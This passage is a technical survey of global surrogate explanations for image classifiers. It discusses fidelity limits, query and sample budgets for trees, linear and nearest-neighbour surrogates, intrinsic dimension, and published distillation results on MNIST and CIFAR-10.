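The later version also includes a formula with the term x₁x₂, where both features are uniformly distributed from −1 to 1. Fixing either feature and averaging over the other makes the term zero, so both features' curves look the same as they would without it, and readers can't detect the interaction from them.

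Correlated features affect a surrogate's interpretation more than its fidelity. In the same bicycle data, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. The additive surrogate's curve for temperature showed a bump, as expected, but so did its curve for "feeling temperature", which they had not changed. The two features have a correlation of 0.988, so the surrogate can assign an effect to either one. Neighbouring pixels are often highly correlated too, so the weight on a single pixel is a poor guide to whether f uses it.

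The choice of format also depends on how well people can use the explanation. Tan and colleagues found that surrogates with explicit interactions, such as trees, tended to be more accurate than additive ones, but machine learning practitioners in their user study made better use of the additive explanations. The study used tabular models, whose additive explanations have a manageable number of curves. An additive surrogate fitted to MNIST pixels would have 784 curves, one per pixel.

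The next table gives the highest possible R² for several functions of 784 independent ±1 pixels.

| What f computes | Ten-level tree | Linear, 30 pixels | Linear, all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of one pixel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The average of all pixels | 1.3% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Whether two particular pixels match | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Whether an even number of 20 particular pixels are light | 0% | 0% | 0% |
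| The corner pixel times the average of the others | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

Neither format fits the function in the last row well, even though the function can be described briefly. It returns the average brightness, with the sign reversed if the corner pixel is dark. A hybrid surrogate, with one test on the corner pixel and a linear formula in each branch, reproduces it exactly. This is a reason to try more than one readable format before concluding that f is too complicated to summarise.

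### Limits for any format

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for limits that apply to every format at once. Rao measures an explanation by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, which covers trees, formulas and anything else that a computer can run. One group of results concerns Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. For pixel values between 0 and 1, and an error of at most δ on every possible image, Rao gives the required length as at most of the order of

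(L/δ)^d · log(L/δ).

Rao concludes that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the input dimension, but the proof does not establish this. The proof divides each side of the input space into m parts and records f's value at the centre of each of the m^d cells. A cell's corner is √d/(2m) from its centre, so m has to be about L√d/(2δ), which makes (L√d/(2δ))^d cells. The last step drops the factor (√d/2)^d, which is harmless when d is fixed but not in a claim about how length grows with d. For MNIST, where d = 784, the missing factor is 14^784, or more than 10^898.

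The conclusion would not follow even if the factor were restored, because the result is only an upper bound. It proves that an explanation of that length is enough, but a shorter one might also be enough. Rao also proves that no f needs an explanation longer than its own shortest program. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights takes about 800 million bits, plus a short program to run it, so its explanation never needs to be longer than that, whatever the value of (L/δ)^d.

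Rao also claims a lower bound, that every explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least the order of L·2^(−k/d). A constant f is a counterexample because it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any L, and a very short program reproduces it without error. Overall brightness is a non-constant counterexample. The proof wrongly assumes that f varies as much as L allows, but L only sets a maximum. It also wrongly assumes that a k-bit program can divide the input space into at most 2^(k+1) regions, but that number limits how many such programs exist, not how many regions one of them can create.

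A correct version replaces "every function" with "some function". It goes back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's 1961 work on the size of function classes, including Lipschitz classes. They used what is now called metric entropy, the logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every member of a class to within ε. With base-2 logarithms, this is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one of these functions. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) uses the same link between entropy and number of bits. *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) bases a similar calculation on the 1961 work.

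A counting argument shows why the entropy is so large:

1. Divide the input space into m^d equal cells and place a small cone-shaped bump in each, with slope L and height L/(2m).
2. Let each bump point either up or down. This gives 2^(m^d) functions, all of which satisfy the Lipschitz condition.
3. Any two of these functions have opposite bumps in at least one cell, so they differ by L/m at its centre. If L/m is greater than 2ε, no single explanation can be within ε of both.
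4. The functions therefore need 2^(m^d) different explanations. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so at least one function needs m^d bits or more.

Since m can be almost L/(2ε), some functions need on the order of (cL/ε)^d bits, where c is a constant. For d = 784, L = 1 and ε = 0.2, we can take m = 2, which gives 2^784, or about 10^236, bits. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) contrasts this exponential growth in d with the linear growth for simpler sets, such as a ball in d-dimensional space.

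This result is a worst case because it concerns the hardest function in the class and requires accuracy at every point of the cube, where nearly all points look like static. A fidelity score is normally an average over images, which is a much easier requirement for smooth functions. In *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures*, Bizeul and Klartag (2025) show that a polynomial of degree m can approximate any function with L = 1 with a mean squared error of at most 1/(m + 1) when the inputs are, for example, independent Gaussian pixels with a variance of 1. On this scale, the largest possible variance of f is 1. The degree needed for a given error does not depend on d, so at a fixed average error the metric entropy grows as a power of d, not exponentially. The same holds if the pixel values are spread evenly over the cube.

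Polynomial growth does not make a surrogate readable. Guaranteeing an error of at most one quarter takes degree 3, and a general polynomial of degree 3 in 784 pixels has about 81 million coefficients. Many functions, such as overall brightness, need far fewer, but Bizeul and Klartag prove a lower bound that grows as a power of d, so some functions have no short description even on average.

Without smoothness, the average case can be as bad as the worst case. Rao considers a yes-or-no function of n two-valued pixels, chosen at random from all such functions, and claims that any explanation of up to nearly 2^n bits almost certainly disagrees with it on at least a quarter of images. That range is too wide, because an explanation could list the correct answers for 60% of the images and answer "yes" for the rest, which would give about 80% agreement with roughly 0.6 × 2^n bits. The counting argument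 behind the theorem is valid up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, which is still around 10^235 for 784 pixels. However, a trained network is very different from a randomly chosen function, since it fits in a file of ordinary size.

Rao also shows that for images that fill only a lower-dimensional part of the input space, the intrinsic dimension replaces d as the exponent. This is an improvement, but it is again only an upper bound, and its proof treats √d raised to the intrinsic dimension as a constant. For images with 150,528 values and an intrinsic dimension of 26, the low end of Pope et al.'s estimates for ImageNet, that constant is about 10^67.

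None of these bounds determine how closely a readable surrogate can match a particular network. A full ten-level tree for ImageNet takes about 37,000 bits, if each test uses 18 bits to identify a pixel value and 8 for the threshold, and each leaf uses 10 to identify a class. Rao proves that an explanation much shorter than f's shortest program must differ from f on at least one input. But the theorem doesn't limit how often they differ, so the surrogate could be wrong about one image in a million or about half of them.

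## Estimating how many labelled images the surrogate needs

Estimation error is the part of a surrogate's error that more queries can reduce. The number of queries needed depends more on the kind of surrogate than on the size of the images. Going from MNIST's 784 values per image to the 150,528 of the common ImageNet format multiplies the calculated number of queries by 1.7 for a ten-level tree and by 192 for a linear formula with one weight per value. For a surrogate flexible enough to follow any smooth function, the worst-case number is impractically large at either size.

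### Small trees

There are only finitely many ten-level trees, so their budget is easy to bound. Suppose each test checks whether one pixel value is above a single fixed threshold, and each leaf outputs one of two classes. A full tree of depth k has 2^k − 1 tests and 2^k leaves, so the number of different trees, |G|, satisfies

|G| ≤ d^(2^k − 1) · 2^(2^k).

This count covers smaller trees too, because a full tree can contain tests that make no difference. The budget then follows in four steps.

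1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single tree's agreement with f on n random queries differs from its true agreement by t or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nt²).
2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the |G| trees is at most |G| times as large.
3. If it happens to none of them, the tree that does best on the queries is at most 2t worse than the best tree of all. At worst, the sample overstates the agreement of the first by t and understates that of the second by t.
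4. Setting 2t = ε and limiting the total probability of failure to δ gives

n ≥ 2(ln|G| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this many queries give a 95% chance that the estimation error is at most five percentage points.

| Depth | Tests | Queries at d = 784 | Queries at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 92,000 | 155,000 |
| 7 | 127 | 751,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6.0 million | 10.3 million |

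The number of pixels matters little because the formula uses only its logarithm. Each test adds ln d to ln|G|, and ln d is 6.7 for MNIST and 11.9 for ImageNet. Depth and precision matter much more. Each extra level roughly doubles the number of tests, and reducing ε from five percentage points to one multiplies the number of queries by 25, to about 150 million for a ten-level tree on MNIST. By the same formula, a more realistic ImageNet tree, with 255 possible thresholds per value and a thousand classes, needs about 20 million queries, compared with 10.3 million for the simplified tree.

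These figures are upper bounds that hold for any f, and far fewer queries may be enough, because Step 2 treats every tree as a separate chance for the sample to be misleading, although many trees give nearly identical answers. If all 1,023 tests were already fixed, the formula would still give 571,000 queries just for choosing the leaves' answers, whereas a direct calculation shows that about 12,000, or a dozen per leaf, keep the average loss to around five points. A dozen images can easily give the wrong majority in a leaf where f is almost evenly split, but a wrong answer there adds little to the loss.

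Far fewer queries would also be needed if some tree in G matched f perfectly. A single disagreement would then rule a tree out, so (ln|G| + ln(1/δ))/ε queries would be enough, or about 151,000 for a ten-level tree at d = 784. Many of the queries are therefore needed to rank trees that are all wrong on many images.

The bound also assumes a perfect search. It applies to the tree that agrees best with f on the queries, which a greedy algorithm may not find. Steps 1 and 2 cover every tree, so with 6.0 million queries, a greedy tree's agreement on its own training images still estimates its true agreement on that population to within 2.5 points. But the builder would not know how much better another tree of the same size could be.

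### Linear surrogates

A linear surrogate with a weight for every pixel value has d numbers to estimate, and its budget grows in proportion. Scale f's output to a variance of 1, and let σ² be the mean squared error of the best linear surrogate, so that its R² is 1 − σ². The expected extra error from fitting the weights by least squares to n queries is

σ²d / (n − d − 1).

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, derive this classical formula assuming that the inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, that the errors are Gaussian with constant variance and independent of the inputs, and that n is greater than d + 1. The next table applies the formula to a classifier for which the best linear surrogate explains half the variance, so σ² = 0.5.

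| Image set | d | Training images | Expected extra error | Images for an extra error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 60,000 | 0.007 | 40,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 0.033 | 157,000 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.28 million | 0.067 | 7.7 million |

On CIFAR-10, the fitted surrogate would have an expected R² of about 0.467. Unlimited queries would raise it to at most 0.5. The approximation error of 0.5 is about 15 times the estimation error on CIFAR-10 and more than seven times the estimation error on ImageNet.

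The formula also predicts a large extra error when there are barely more images than weights. With 160,000 ImageNet images, the expected extra error is about 7.9 times the variance of f's output, so a constant guess would be far better. With fewer images than weights, infinitely many sets of weights fit the queries equally well.

It may seem odd to speak of noise when f always gives the same output for the same image. If f were exactly linear, there would indeed be none, and d linearly independent images would determine all d weights without error. The noise comes from whatever the surrogate can't represent. Sudjianto and Burakov work this out for a surrogate that sees only r linear combinations of the inputs. If the part of the signal it misses has variance B, and there is no other noise, its expected error is

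B + rB / (n − r − 1).

B sets a minimum error that a larger sample cannot reduce, and it also acts as noise that makes the weights harder to estimate. A better format therefore reduces both errors.

The table's figures are approximate because pixels are not Gaussian and the part of f that a linear surrogate misses usually depends on the image. Sudjianto and Burakov tested other input distributions in simulations with five inputs. With heavy-tailed inputs, the extra error was 35% higher than the formula predicts at 12 samples and 7% higher at 95. With evenly spread inputs, it was 10% and 2% lower than predicted.

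The formula is more likely to underestimate the extra error than to overestimate it. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that when the true function is linear with independent noise, no input distribution allows a guaranteed extra error below σ²d/(n − d + 1), which is almost the value for Gaussian inputs. He also shows that the extra error stays close to σ²d/n when the true function is not linear, if n is much larger than d and the inputs meet certain conditions. One condition excludes inputs for which some combination of pixels is usually constant. Images often violate it, since a border pixel may be black in nearly every handwritten digit. People fitting a surrogate can drop such pixels or penalise large weights.

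A formula with a few dozen weights needs fewer queries. If the builder fixes 30 pixels in advance, 30 replaces d, and 10,000 queries bring the extra error down to about 0.003 even with σ² = 0.9. Choosing the pixels from the data takes more queries, but the increase depends on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 30 pixels, which is about 125 at d = 784 and 283 at d = 150,528.

### Flexible surrogates

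A nearest-neighbour surrogate returns f's output on the most similar labelled image. With enough labelled images, it can approximate any continuous f as closely as needed, but the number required can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, prove error bounds for functions of images with pixel values between 0 and 1, where the output changes by no more than the largest change in any single pixel value. Any method that builds a surrogate from n noise-free queries has a worst-case average error of at least n^(−1/d)/8, and a simple grid of queries achieves n^(−1/d) or better. The lower bound comes from a "fooling function", which gives each image its distance to the nearest query. This function and its negative are both 0 at every query, so a method builds the same surrogate for both. The surrogate's average error on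 at least one of them must therefore be no smaller than the fooling function's average value.

That average is large because queries cover so little of a high-dimensional space. If we centre a cube on each of a million queries and make the cubes' total volume half that of the space, each cube is 98% as wide as the space at d = 784. At least half of all possible images lie outside the cubes, and each of those differs from every query by at least 0.49 in some pixel.

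An exact value is known for grids. In *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012), Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues cite Sukharev's formula for the smallest possible worst-case error in estimating f's average from n = m^d queries:

d/(2d + 2) · n^(−1/d).

The same value holds for the mean absolute difference between f and a surrogate. A single query, at the uniform mid-grey image, gives a worst-case error of 0.499 at d = 784. To halve this error, the builder must double m, which multiplies the number of queries by 2^784, or about 10^236.

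Krieg and Ullrich report that the exponential growth remains even if f is required to have any fixed number of bounded derivatives. Even if all derivatives of every order are bounded by 1, guaranteeing any error below 1 at every point takes at least 2^392 queries for 784 inputs. Requiring a gentler slope does not help much either. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) proves that exponential growth disappears if the maximum slope, measured against straight-line distance, shrinks faster than 1/√d. But an all-black and an all-white image are only √d apart, so such a function would be almost constant for large d.

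Noise makes the rate slightly worse. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) cites Stone's 1982 work for the best possible rate under Gaussian noise, n^(−1/(d+2)) for functions with a limited slope. Halving the error then takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples, four times the noise-free factor. Queries to f are normally noise-free, but giving the surrogate only a summary of each image has a similar effect, because two images with the same summary can get different outputs.

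The figure of 10^236 overstates the difficulty in one respect, because the fooling function depends on the queries, whereas a real classifier exists before the builder draws any images. With n random images, the builder can estimate the average of f's output with an error proportional to 1/√n in any dimension. Approximating all of f is harder. Krieg and Ullrich explain that random sampling often helps when the measure is average squared error, but often does not when the error must be small on every image. For one class of very smooth functions, an expected error of 0.1 takes on the order of d^2.3 random samples. Leaving aside a constant factor, that is about 4.6 million at d = 784 and 840 billion at d = 150,528. These numbers are far below 2^d, but they still grow quickly with the number of pixels.

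Structure in f does the most to reduce the number of labelled images needed. Krieg and Ullrich's list of functions that a manageable number of queries can recover includes sums of terms that each depend on only a few inputs. Additive surrogates have the same form, so the assumptions that let a function be learned from fewer labels can also make it readable, but f may not satisfy them.

Engineers ran into this problem when building surrogates for slow computer simulations. Lataniotis, Marelli and Sudret (2020), in *Extending classical surrogate modelling to high dimensions through supervised dimensionality reduction*, put the traditional limit for many flexible methods at around 100 inputs. Their approach handles up to about 10,000 by compressing the inputs and choosing the compression by how well the resulting surrogate performs.

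### Intrinsic dimension

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the number of pixels may be the wrong exponent. The 2021 estimates of intrinsic dimension by Pope and colleagues rely on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruples it if they fill a plane, and multiplies it by 2^m in m dimensions. If T_j(x) is the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from N images and k neighbours is

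m = [ (1/(N(k − 1))) Σᵢ Σ_{j<k} ln(T_k(xᵢ)/T_j(xᵢ)) ]^(−1).

In high dimensions, an image's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms are close to 0 and the estimate is large. The results varied with k, which ranged from 3 to 20.

| Image set | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Factor for halving the error (2^m) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 to 13 | 128 to 8,192 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 8,192 to 67 million |
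| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | 67 million to 8.8 trillion |

The last column repeats the halving calculation with the intrinsic dimension as the exponent. For MNIST, the low estimate makes the requirement almost practical, since a builder with 60,000 images would need 7.7 million to halve the error. For ImageNet, even with the low estimate, a builder with 1.28 million photographs would need 86 trillion.

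The true dimensions may well be higher. Pope and colleagues checked their method on dog pictures from an image generator that takes 128 numbers as input. When they varied only 10 of the numbers, the estimates were correctly around 10. But with 10,000 images, the estimates were nearly the same whether they varied 64 numbers or all 128, at about 20 for k = 3 and 32 for k = 20. The method apparently can't distinguish such high dimensions with so few images. They also added noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, and the estimates were only 20 to 28. They attribute such shortfalls to a lack of samples and to noise that accounts for little of the variation between images.

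For CIFAR-10, three other estimators gave quite different answers of 7, 11 and 96. Pope and colleagues trust these estimators less because they did poorly on the generated dog pictures, but the spread is a reason not to base the sample size on any one figure.

The most direct evidence in "The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" that pixel count matters little comes from an experiment with generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. The researchers let all 128 of the generator's input numbers vary and resized the pictures to squares with sides from 16 to 256 pixels (768 to 196,608 values). They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell the breeds apart on increasingly large training sets. Picture size had little or no effect on how many images the network needed to reach a given test error. When they instead fixed the size at 32 × 32 and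 let 16, 32, 64 or 128 input numbers vary, the network needed more images as more numbers varied.

The resizing method copied existing pixels, so the larger pictures contained no new detail. The experiment is therefore more like the earlier example of duplicated pixels than a switch to a sharper camera. It also does not confirm the halving factors. Pope and colleagues note that networks often learn from a few hundred or a few thousand images per class, far fewer than 2^26. Rates for the hardest smooth function poorly predict how many images a network suited to photographs needs, and a ResNet is not a readable surrogate anyway.

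### Whether trees benefit from low intrinsic dimension

A tree that tests one pixel at a time may not benefit when images vary in only a few ways. Verma, Kpotufe and Dasgupta (2012), in *Which Spatial Partition Trees are Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension?*, studied how fast the groups of data in a tree's cells shrink from level to level. A smooth f varies little within a small cell. They cite a dataset constructed by Dasgupta and Freund whose intrinsic dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. On this dataset, a tree that tests one input at a time needs as many levels as there are inputs before the diameter of the data in its cells halves.

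As an example of images with this property, suppose every image is uniformly grey except for one pixel, which may be anywhere and may be lighter or darker than the rest. Which pixel differs and by how much are enough to describe each image completely. But testing one pixel doesn't distinguish between images in which other pixels differ. A tree with 784 pixels to check could make hundreds of tests and still have very different images in the same cell.

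This failure does not always occur. In one experiment, Verma and colleagues embedded data from a smooth curve in spaces of up to 80 dimensions. After about seven levels, trees that split the most spread-out input at its median shrank their cells at about the same rate in every space. Trees that cycled through the inputs and cut each range in half did worse.

Tests that combine many pixels have stronger guarantees. In *Random projection trees for vector quantization*, Dasgupta and Freund (2008) split the data at the median along a random direction, which amounts to thresholding a random weighted sum of all the pixels. They prove that, regardless of the total number of pixels, each split reduces the average squared distance between points in a cell by a fraction proportional to 1/m, where m is the intrinsic dimension near that cell. In *Random Projection Trees Revisited*, Dhesi and Kar (2010)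 extended the guarantee to data on smooth low-dimensional surfaces. Verma and colleagues also predicted the angle of a rotating teapot from 1,500-pixel images. Trees with split directions fitted to the data had the lowest errors, followed by trees with random directions.

This improvement makes a global surrogate harder to read, because a random weighted sum of 150,528 values is harder to state than a test such as "pixel 412 is bright". Ten levels are also too few to benefit much from the guarantee, since with m = 26 the guaranteed reduction over ten splits is at most about a third.

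These results concern trees that divide the images without using f's outputs. The tests in a fitted surrogate tree are chosen to help predict f, so the tree doesn't need small cells if f depends on only a few pixels. Low intrinsic dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small tree to predict f accurately.

### Approximation error or sample size

The curse of dimensionality affects readable and flexible surrogates differently, as the earlier "mostly light" classifier shows. At d = 784, 6.0 million queries are enough to guarantee that a ten-level tree's agreement with the classifier is within five percentage points of the best such a tree can achieve, but that best is only about 53.5%.

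A nearest-neighbour surrogate has no such limit, but it would need about 10^198 images to reach 90% agreement with f. With 60,000 random images, the one closest to a new image typically matches it in only about 58% of pixels, and the surrogate agrees with f about 55% of the time. If f outputs the total brightness instead of just the class, a linear surrogate avoids both problems, since 784 linearly independent images determine its weights exactly.

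Correlated pixels make real photographs easier for both tree and nearest-neighbour surrogates, but there is still a trade-off between approximation error and the number of labelled images needed. A surrogate small enough to read needs a manageable number of images, so high dimensionality hurts it mainly through approximation error. A flexible surrogate has little approximation error but needs more images than are available. Enlarging a tree gradually reduces its approximation error but increases the number of images it needs, often for little gain in accuracy. For overall brightness at d = 784, each extra level roughly doubles the bound on the number of queries and raises the limit on variance explained by only 0.13 percentage points.

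## What fidelity published surrogates of image classifiers have reached

In published experiments on MNIST, an ordinary ten-level decision tree agreed with a neural network on about 86% of test images, and an eight-level tree that weighs every pixel at each node agreed on about 97%. On CIFAR-10, student networks without convolution (applying the same small set of weights at every position in an image) agreed with their teacher on at most 81% of test images, even with tens of millions of weights. Most of these results date from 2014 to 2018, and newer work on readable surrogates seems to have moved mainly to tabular data or to features from inside the network.

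### Working out agreement from accuracy

Most of the papers report accuracy on the true labels, not fidelity. The two models' accuracies still limit how often they can agree, as in the earlier examples from Stanton and colleagues. If the network has accuracy a, and the surrogate has a lower accuracy b on the same test images, then

a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − (a − b).

The lower limit is the smallest possible share of images that both models classify correctly. The upper limit holds because the network must be right and the surrogate wrong on at least a − b of the images. The limits are 2(1 − a) apart, twice the network's error rate. Knowing the surrogate's accuracy thus narrows agreement to a range two percentage points wide for a network that is 99% accurate, and 12 points wide for one that is 94% accurate.

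### Trees on handwritten digits

Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, fitted ordinary decision trees, which test one pixel at a time, to a convolutional network that was 99.25% accurate on MNIST. They trained the trees on 55,000 images to predict the network's logits, the ten raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. Each leaf stores ten average scores, and the tree predicts the class with the highest. For comparison, they also fitted trees to the true labels using two splitting rules. The next table shows the better of these two at each depth limit, and adds the range of agreement with the network that the accuracies allow.

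| Depth | Accuracy, fitted to labels | Accuracy, fitted to network | Possible agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68.49% | 71.19% | 70.4–71.9% |
| 7 | 75.34% | 76.85% | 76.1–77.6% |
| 8 | 80.07% | 81.25% | 80.5–82.0% |
| 9 | 83.04% | 85.12% | 84.4–85.9% |
| 10 | 84.50% | 86.55% | 85.8–87.3% |
| No limit | 87.4% | 88.28% | 87.5–89.0% |

The seventh, eighth and ninth levels each add about four to six points of accuracy, but the tenth adds only 1.4, and removing the limit adds another 1.7. Larger, less readable trees would therefore still not have come close to matching the network. A tree of unlimited size can reproduce any classifier of digital images, so the unlimited tree's remaining disagreement with the network, about 11% or more, must come from too few images or a poor choice of tests. These figures are not enough to determine how much of the ten-level tree's error comes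 from its size limit and how much from these other causes.

The surrogate was more accurate than the tree fitted to labels at every depth, so it passes the check that Eshbaugh's insurance example suggested. However, it beat the better label-fitted tree by only 1.2 to 2.7 points when depth was limited.

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) used trees that treat each pixel of a flattened image as a separate feature. The pixels that mattered to their predictions were few and scattered across the image instead of forming compact regions. A person can therefore follow every pixel test in such a tree without learning what shape it responds to.

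Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, got much closer to their network with a different kind of tree. In a soft tree, each node i calculates the probability of taking the right-hand branch as

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)).

Here wᵢ is a filter with one weight for every pixel, bᵢ is a constant, β controls how sharp the decision is, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Each leaf has a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree outputs those of the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton trained all the nodes together by gradient descent, so they did not have to choose the tests greedily.

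An eight-level soft decision tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy on MNIST when trained on the true labels. Training it on a combination of the labels and the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76%, compared with 99.21% for the network. These accuracies imply that the tree and the network agreed on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the images. Because the targets included the true labels, this tree was not purely a surrogate, and training it on the network's outputs alone might have given a slightly different result.

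The soft tree was 15.5 points more accurate than Liu and colleagues' ordinary tree of the same depth, probably in large part because it uses all the pixels at every node. A single soft node can measure overall brightness, for example, which an ordinary ten-level tree may hardly capture. But the two experiments also used different networks and fitting methods, so the difference does not show the effect of the tree type alone.

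However, the soft tree is harder to read than an ordinary tree. To explain one answer from an ordinary eight-level tree, a reader needs at most eight pixel positions and eight thresholds. The soft tree's explanation consists of eight filters with 784 weights each, or 6,272 weights, and the whole tree has about 200,000. Filters can be displayed as pictures, and some of them make sense. In a smaller, four-level tree, one node separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two places that would close the open side of a 3. Most readers would still find it hard to work out how hundreds of positive and negative weights combine on a particular image.

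*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) directly trains trees that use yes-or-no tests instead of probabilities. It warns that converting a trained soft tree into this form causes severe inaccuracies. Each test still applies a filter, comparing a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) derives a tree from a convolutional network's own weights. The tree's depth then depends on the number of units in the network. The first layer of Liu and colleagues' network alone has 25,088 units, so a tree with one test per unit would be far too deep to read.

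### Large students on CIFAR-10

The most detailed evidence for colour photographs comes from student networks much larger than any readable surrogate. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2014) trained shallow networks to reproduce the logits of deeper ones. On speech recordings, a student with one hidden layer did about as well as an ordinary network with three hidden layers and a similar number of weights. Ba and Caruana saw little evidence that shallow networks were limited in what they could represent, and mainly blamed the training procedures.

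Their evidence from CIFAR-10 was weaker. The student had one convolutional layer, because networks without convolution had done poorly at every depth in preliminary experiments. It had about 70 million weights and learned from 1.05 million images, most of them from a larger collection of unlabelled photographs. Its accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for its teacher, an ensemble of four networks.

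*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras et al., 2016) repeated the test with a stronger teacher and smaller students.

1. They trained 129 deep convolutional networks and combined 16 of them by averaging their logits. This teacher was 93.8% accurate, while the best single network reached 92.78%.
2. They mirrored, cropped and recoloured 40,000 photographs at random to produce enough images for 160 epochs, or passes through the training set. They saved the teacher's logits for every image. This gave 6.4 million labelled images, which all the students received in the same order.
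3. They trained students with 1, 3.16, 10 and 31.6 million weights. Some had one to five hidden layers and no convolution, and others had one to four convolutional layers.
4. For each type and size of student, an automatic search tuned the learning rate, the layer widths and other settings. This made it less likely that a student would do badly just because of poor settings.

The next table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest students, and the agreement with the teacher that is possible for the largest.

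| Student | 1 million weights | 31.6 million weights | Possible agreement (31.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 70.2% | 64.0–76.4% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 74.3% | 68.1–80.5% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.5% | 65.3–77.7% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% | 81.5–93.9% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% | 84.1–96.5% |
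| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 92.3% | 86.1–98.5% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 86.4–98.8% |

The number of convolutional layers affected the students' accuracy much more than their size did. The smallest student with one convolutional layer was about ten percentage points more accurate than the best student with none, although it had only about a thirtieth as many weights. The largest student with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than the smallest with two.

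The likely reason is that useful patterns can appear anywhere in a photograph. If a 5 × 5 colour pattern helps to identify a wheel, a convolutional filter needs only 75 weights to detect it at all 784 positions where it fits in a 32 × 32 image. A fully connected layer would need 784 units with 3,072 weights each, or about 2.4 million weights, and would have to learn the pattern separately at every position. Recognising a vehicle also depends on how small patterns are arranged, and further convolutional layers can detect those arrangements at any position.

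The 6.4 million labels did not make up for the missing convolution, but approximation error may not explain the whole gap. In theory, one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function, but 31.6 million weights may be too few. Search error probably contributed too, because the largest students with five hidden layers did worse than those with two. The labelled images were also variations on only 40,000 photographs, so new photographs might have helped. Even so, Urban and colleagues think it very unlikely that a shallow student without convolution, using 100 million weights or fewer, could match a convolutional one.

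These results revised Ba and Caruana's conclusion. Urban and colleagues' best student with one convolutional layer was more accurate than the 2014 student and had less than half as many weights, but it was 6.1 points behind its teacher, while the 2014 student was 3.2 points behind its own. The 2014 student's gap was smaller partly because its teacher was weaker. Urban and colleagues conclude that students need at least three or four convolutional layers to be highly accurate on CIFAR-10.

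An ordinary tree or a linear formula on pixels also lacks convolution and has far fewer parameters, so it would be surprising if a readable surrogate of this kind agreed with a strong CIFAR-10 network on more than 80% of test images. Even large networks rarely agree perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that top-1 agreement was always below 100% in experiments where student and teacher had the same architecture.

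### Rule sets and other recent work

Rule-based classifiers can also use convolution. A Tsetlin machine learns many logical rules, each combining several conditions on the pixels, and chooses a class by counting the rules that apply. The convolutional version checks each rule on small patches across the image. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and Helin, 2025) reports 98.5% accuracy on MNIST, about ten points more than Liu and colleagues' tree without a depth limit. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 86.56%, close to the 88.07% of ResNet-50, a standard deep network.

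CIFAR-10 is harder for these machines. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reports 65% accuracy for a convolutional machine with 2,000 rules per class, and cites 82.8% as the best result for a combination of machines. Each rule is readable on its own, but few people would read all 20,000 rules across the ten classes. These machines also learned from true labels instead of a network's outputs, so their results indicate how well such rules can classify images, not how faithfully they can imitate a network.

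Recent figures for readable surrogates that take pixels as input are scarce. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) used a neural network's predictions to help train networks of simple logic gates, but only on 20 tabular datasets. Some of these students were more accurate than their teachers, so they were not exact copies. *Convolutional Model Trees* (2025) proposes trees designed for images but describes itself as an "ideas" paper. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) report 98.4% balanced fidelity for single ImageNet classes, but their scorecards are built on a network's internal features, so this figure is not a benchmark for pixel-input surrogates.

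### Pixel count or a harder task

CIFAR-10 images have roughly four times as many values as MNIST images, and the published students without convolution fall much further behind their teachers on CIFAR-10. Input size may not explain the whole gap, because CIFAR-10 is also a harder task. Its animals and vehicles appear from many angles and in many positions, whereas MNIST digits are centred on a plain background. The published surrogates for the two datasets also differ in format and size.

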